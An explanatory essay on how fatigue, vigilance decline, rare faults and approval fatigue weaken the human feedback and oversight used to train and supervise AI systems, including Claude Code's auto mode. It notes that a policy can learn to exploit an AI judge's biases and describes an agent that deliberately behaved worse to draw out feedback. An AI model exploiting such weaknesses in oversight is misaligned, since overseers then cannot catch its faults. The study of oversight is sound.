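One label at a 10% error rate therefore carries nearly as much information as three at 25%. The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, or about 900 an hour. If an overseer worked at that pace and her error rate rose from 10% in the first hour to 25% in the second, her labels would provide about 480 bits in the first hour and about 170 in the second, for the same pay.

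Correcting labeling errors by taking a majority vote on each pair requires many extra labels. If each label has a 25% chance of being wrong, the majority of three is still wrong 16% of the time, and the majority of five about 10% of the time. Voting also discards the difference between a narrow win and a unanimous one, which a reward model fitted to every label can use.

Working faster and less carefully is sometimes better, though. An overseer who doubles her speed supplies more information per hour as long as her extra errors are random and raise her error rate from 10% to no more than about 21%.

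In Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, human labels often worked about as well as 40% fewer labels from a program that made no mistakes. If random errors on evenly balanced pairs accounted for the whole difference, the error rate would be about 8%. The true rate may have been lower, because the team also blamed inconsistency between contractors and the uneven pace of their work. When a contractor labels hundreds of clips in one sitting and then stops, the reward model gets many labels from one stage of training and few from the next.

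Errors can do more harm than the formula implies. For the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues built simulated teachers, each with one human failing. One reversed its preference on 10% of pairs, however obvious the better clip was. In theory, a learner needs about twice as many labels from this teacher as from a perfect one. In the tests, both algorithms they tried often performed poorly with this teacher. The reward models lacked the allowance for careless answers that Christiano and colleagues had used. Label smoothing, a standard way to keep a model from relying too heavily on its labels, didn't help.

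### The vigilance decrement

In 1948, Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched for brief, occasional signals. They detected a smaller share of them after the first half hour, a decline now called the vigilance decrement. According to Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a phone call, a half-hour break or information about their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline usually sets in within 20 to 35 minutes, that half of it occurs in the first 15, and that it sets in earlier on harder tasks.

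Researchers still disagree about what declines. A watcher may become worse at telling signals from background (a loss of sensitivity), or she may see them as well as before but want stronger evidence before she reports one (a change of criterion). In 1963, one pair of researchers found only a change of criterion, while another pair found a loss of sensitivity. The watcher may also stop attending for a while and miss whatever appears. When researchers reanalysed a large dataset with a method that separates these three explanations, they found evidence of such lapses in place of the apparent loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate still think a real loss of sensitivity may occur in some tasks.

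Lapses would matter most for preference labels. An overseer comparing two answers has to choose one, so she guesses when she isn't paying attention. If she errs on 10% of pairs when she is paying attention, and lapses on three of every eight, her overall error rate is 25%. If she could recognise and skip the pairs where she lapses, the other five labels would together carry about 75% more information than all eight, including the guesses.

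### Is attention a fixed supply?

According to one theory, concentrating uses up a limited mental resource that only rest can restore. According to another, people keep the same capacity but gradually give more of it to other thoughts because the task no longer seems worth the effort.

Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, tested these theories on 595 students. For nine minutes, characters flashed on a screen, and the students had to press a key for a zero but not for a D or a backward D. The task had five blocks separated by ten-second pauses, during which half of the students saw their accuracy for the block they had just finished and the rest saw only a countdown.

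Sensitivity fell by 0.17 standard deviations per block without feedback, but by only 0.03 with it. Both groups did the same work and had the same rest, so if the work were draining a limited resource, that resource should have run down in both. Some earlier studies found that even false feedback helped, which fits an explanation based on motivation. A few others found no benefit from feedback.

In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) describe two further studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced the decline. They conclude that no single theory explains all the evidence. It seems safe to say that people don't have a fixed number of careful judgements to give each day. But we can learn little from a nine-minute task about the sixth hour of a labelling shift, when ordinary tiredness may matter more than interest.

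These results suggest that overseers need feedback too, but it is harder to give when they label preference data. Robison's program had a record of which characters were zeros, whereas *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference data have no true label against which to check an annotator. A team can tell overseers how accurate they are only on test items whose answers it already knows. It can also tell them how often they agree with one another, but this could reward them for going along with the majority.

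### Rare faults

As a policy improves, its bad outputs become rarer, and people are worse at finding rare things. In the experiment that established this, cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect.

At those rates, overseers checking 1,000 outputs would miss 35 faults if 500 of the outputs were faulty, and 3 if only ten were. Fewer faults get through in total when faults are rare, but overseers are much less likely to catch any particular one. This is a problem for those who rely on feedback throughout training, because they need the late labels to catch whatever problems remain.

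In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much stronger evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to distinguish targets from distractors did not change significantly. The average shift is probably too large, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, but its direction was consistent.

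Feedback after every judgement was associated with a larger shift. When faults are rare, such feedback mostly confirms that there was no fault, so people learn to expect none. Feedback after a whole block was not associated with a larger shift, although this evidence came from a single publication. Periodic summaries may therefore be safer for overseers than immediate feedback on each judgement.

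People's standards can also change when they get no feedback on their judgments. In some experiments, people who sorted items one at a time without feedback began to include borderline cases in a category as clear examples became rarer. An overseer who has stopped seeing rude answers might start marking curt ones as rude. Her standard would then change as the policy improved, so her labels from different months would mean different things.

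Planting known faults among the real work can help people find the real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, when only 10% of displays contained a T. In one block, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback to 250 ordinary ones, either scattered throughout or grouped in the middle. Students found more of the real targets with either arrangement, and false alarms stayed rare.

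In further experiments, when students looked for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the planted displays contained it. Eye tracking showed that the planted targets drew students' gaze towards items with similar features. The benefit seemed to come from making targets feel more common, not from the feedback itself. Planted faults should therefore help overseers catch kinds of error the team already knows about, such as invented citations, but would do little to help them catch an exploit nobody has seen before. They also take up time; in this experiment, one display in six was planted.

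### Annotator fatigue, measured and assumed

Few studies have measured how annotators' work changes over time. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana. Their agreement beyond chance fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Because the students chose from five labels, these scores mean that any two of them agreed on about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the seventh.

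Two of the students also gave long runs of the same label more often in later batches, which suggests that they had stopped thinking about each tweet. Speed was a poor warning sign of falling agreement, because the students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most sharply after their pace had levelled off.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day passed. But they labelled tweets at nearly the same time mainly in the early batches, and later batches coincided with coursework deadlines and the end of term. The study can't separate the effect of the time gap from the effects of fatigue, distraction or a gradual change in standards. Near-perfect agreement within a minute might even mean the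 students were talking to each other, though the software hid their labels from one another.

A laboratory study of a labelling tool, *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024), found that annotators began to show signs of fatigue after an hour. Neither study asked people which of two answers they preferred.

Work on preference labels mostly assumes that annotators get tired. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) takes the idea from psychology. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue among the influences on judgement and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for labels that drift. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) tests a system that accounts for mood and fatigue, but it uses simulated annotators that become more tired after a set number of labels. The experiment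 can show whether the system copes with that pattern, but not whether people tire that way.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains why there is so little evidence. Available datasets usually contain prompts, responses and choices, often with timestamps, but seldom record how long a rater had been working, when they took breaks or what they had read before. Most public evidence of strain concerns people who moderate harmful content, and it may not apply to people who compare helpful answers.

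Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also suggest that strain could give overseers who work under similar conditions a shared bias, for example towards warmer and more reassuring answers. They present this as a hypothesis and propose ways to test it. As a simpler first step, a company could show overseers some of the same pairs of answers early and late in a shift. How often they reversed their choices would measure inconsistency, but would not reveal a bias that lasts all day.

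### Trainers who stop giving feedback

People who train an agent by hand may give less feedback as they tire. In a 2001 experiment, Charles Isbell and colleagues let users of an online text world reward and punish a software agent named Cobot, and the users gave less feedback over time. It is hard to tell why a trainer goes quiet. The trainer may be bored, or may see nothing left to correct, which is one reason COACH's designers expected praise to decline.

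In *How Humans Teach Agents* (2012), Bradley Knox and colleagues tested a way to restore feedback when trainers become less active. Their agent, trained with TAMER, deliberately chose worse actions at those times, and trainers responded with more feedback. This suggests that trainers had given less feedback partly because they were satisfied with the agent's behavior. The drawback of using this method generally is that the agent has to behave badly to get more feedback.

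Guangliang Li and colleagues varied what trainers could see in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013). In their study of 51 people, one display showed how uncertain the agent was and another showed how well it was performing. Both led people to train longer and give more feedback, but only the performance display produced better agents. Li and colleagues suggest that people worked to improve whichever measure they were shown. Similarly, a company that shows its overseers a running count of labels may get more labels but not a better model.

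### Questions that people can't answer

Some labels are bad because the question is too hard. Asking people to compare pairs of clips on which several reward models disagree can make this problem worse. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, found that such pairs often looked identical to people. Two clips might differ only slightly in the positions of a robot's joints, which a program can score but a person can hardly see.

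Under the bits formula, the information in a label depends on how often people err as well as on how unsure the reward model is. Suppose the model gives each clip in a pair a 50% chance of being the better one, but the clips are so alike that people choose wrongly 40% of the time. A label then provides 0.03 bits of information. If the model is 80% sure of the winner in a second pair and people err only 10% of the time, a label provides 0.36 bits, about twelve times as much. A system that chose pairs only by the model's uncertainty would still pick the first.

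Hejna and Sadigh let people skip difficult pairs, included more pairs chosen at random, and let the policy train for longer between feedback sessions. They made these changes together, so we can't tell how much skipping contributed. In their main method, they first trained the reward model on ten earlier tasks, so it needed about a twentieth as many labels on a new one. In the robot-arm tasks, people also found this method's questions easier than those of the older PEBBLE algorithm, probably because the robot soon began to handle objects and its clips looked more distinct.

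B-Pref tested one simulated teacher that skipped pairs in which neither clip showed much of the desired behaviour, and another that could declare a tie. On the harder walking task, both led to better results than a teacher that always picked the correct winner. This suggests that forcing a choice between two equally good or equally bad clips wastes effort, even for a simulated teacher that can't get tired.

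The format of a question also affects how much feedback a person can give. Christiano and colleagues noticed that overseers needed some time just to understand what was happening in a very short clip, while for longer clips, judging time grew in proportion to length. They chose the shortest clips for which judging time was still proportional to length, so that people spent less of their time working out what was happening.

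### Letting an AI judge take the easy cases

People can get bored labeling thousands of pairs, so developers can give most of the labeling to a language model and save people for the pairs it handles badly. In *RLTHF* (2025), Yifei Xu and colleagues had a language model label every pair and trained a reward model on the results. They used the pattern of the reward model's scores to find labels that were probably wrong, asked people to correct those, and repeated the process. On two standard datasets, this matched training on full human labels with 6–7% of the human annotation.

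For *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), Lester James Miranda and colleagues collected both human and AI labels for about 10,000 pairs and trained a model to predict which mixture would produce the best reward model. The chosen mixtures beat labels from either source alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns, so it isn't always best to give people the hardest prompts.

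Routing may also make rare faults easier to find. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs have a serious fault, and an AI judge sends a person 100 outputs, including 9 of the faulty ones. Faults then make up 9% of what she sees instead of 1%, so she is less likely to expect to find none, but she never sees the tenth faulty output.

The AI judge's confident mistakes go straight into the training data. If it labels 9,300 of 10,000 pairs and gets 4% of them wrong, that adds 372 wrong labels. Many may share a cause, such as a preference for answers written in the judge's own style, which the policy can learn to exploit. If people checked a random sample of the easy cases, the team could estimate this error rate. The mixed queue would also probably be less tiring for them than one made up entirely of difficult pairs.

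### How users of coding agents approve and interrupt

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask its user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

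That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the requests probably concern safe, routine commands. But it does mean that users have to catch rare faults among many safe requests. Even if users considered every decision perfectly, an answer that is "yes" 97% of the time would carry only about 0.19 bits, the same as a tired overseer's label when both answers are equally likely. Reviewing many routine requests could still be worthwhile if it led a user to refuse one destructive command, since bits don't measure how much a decision matters.

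In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its models. According to The Decoder, new users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports that this share rises to more than 40% by about 750 sessions, while interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often when something seems unusual.

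Experienced users therefore seem to stop checking every action and instead watch and step in, much like the teachers who saved their advice for important moments. There are other explanations. A user who approves each step can refuse a bad one, so she has less need to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), acknowledges that some of the change may just be users adjusting the default settings to suit themselves. The figures count interruptions but don't show how many were justified, or how many mistakes users missed.

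Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several of its plans. In this mode, a model checks actions in place of the user. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The comparison is with users' ordinary reviewing, in which they approve 97% of requests, so it doesn't show that the model would do better than someone who saw only a few requests a day and read each one.
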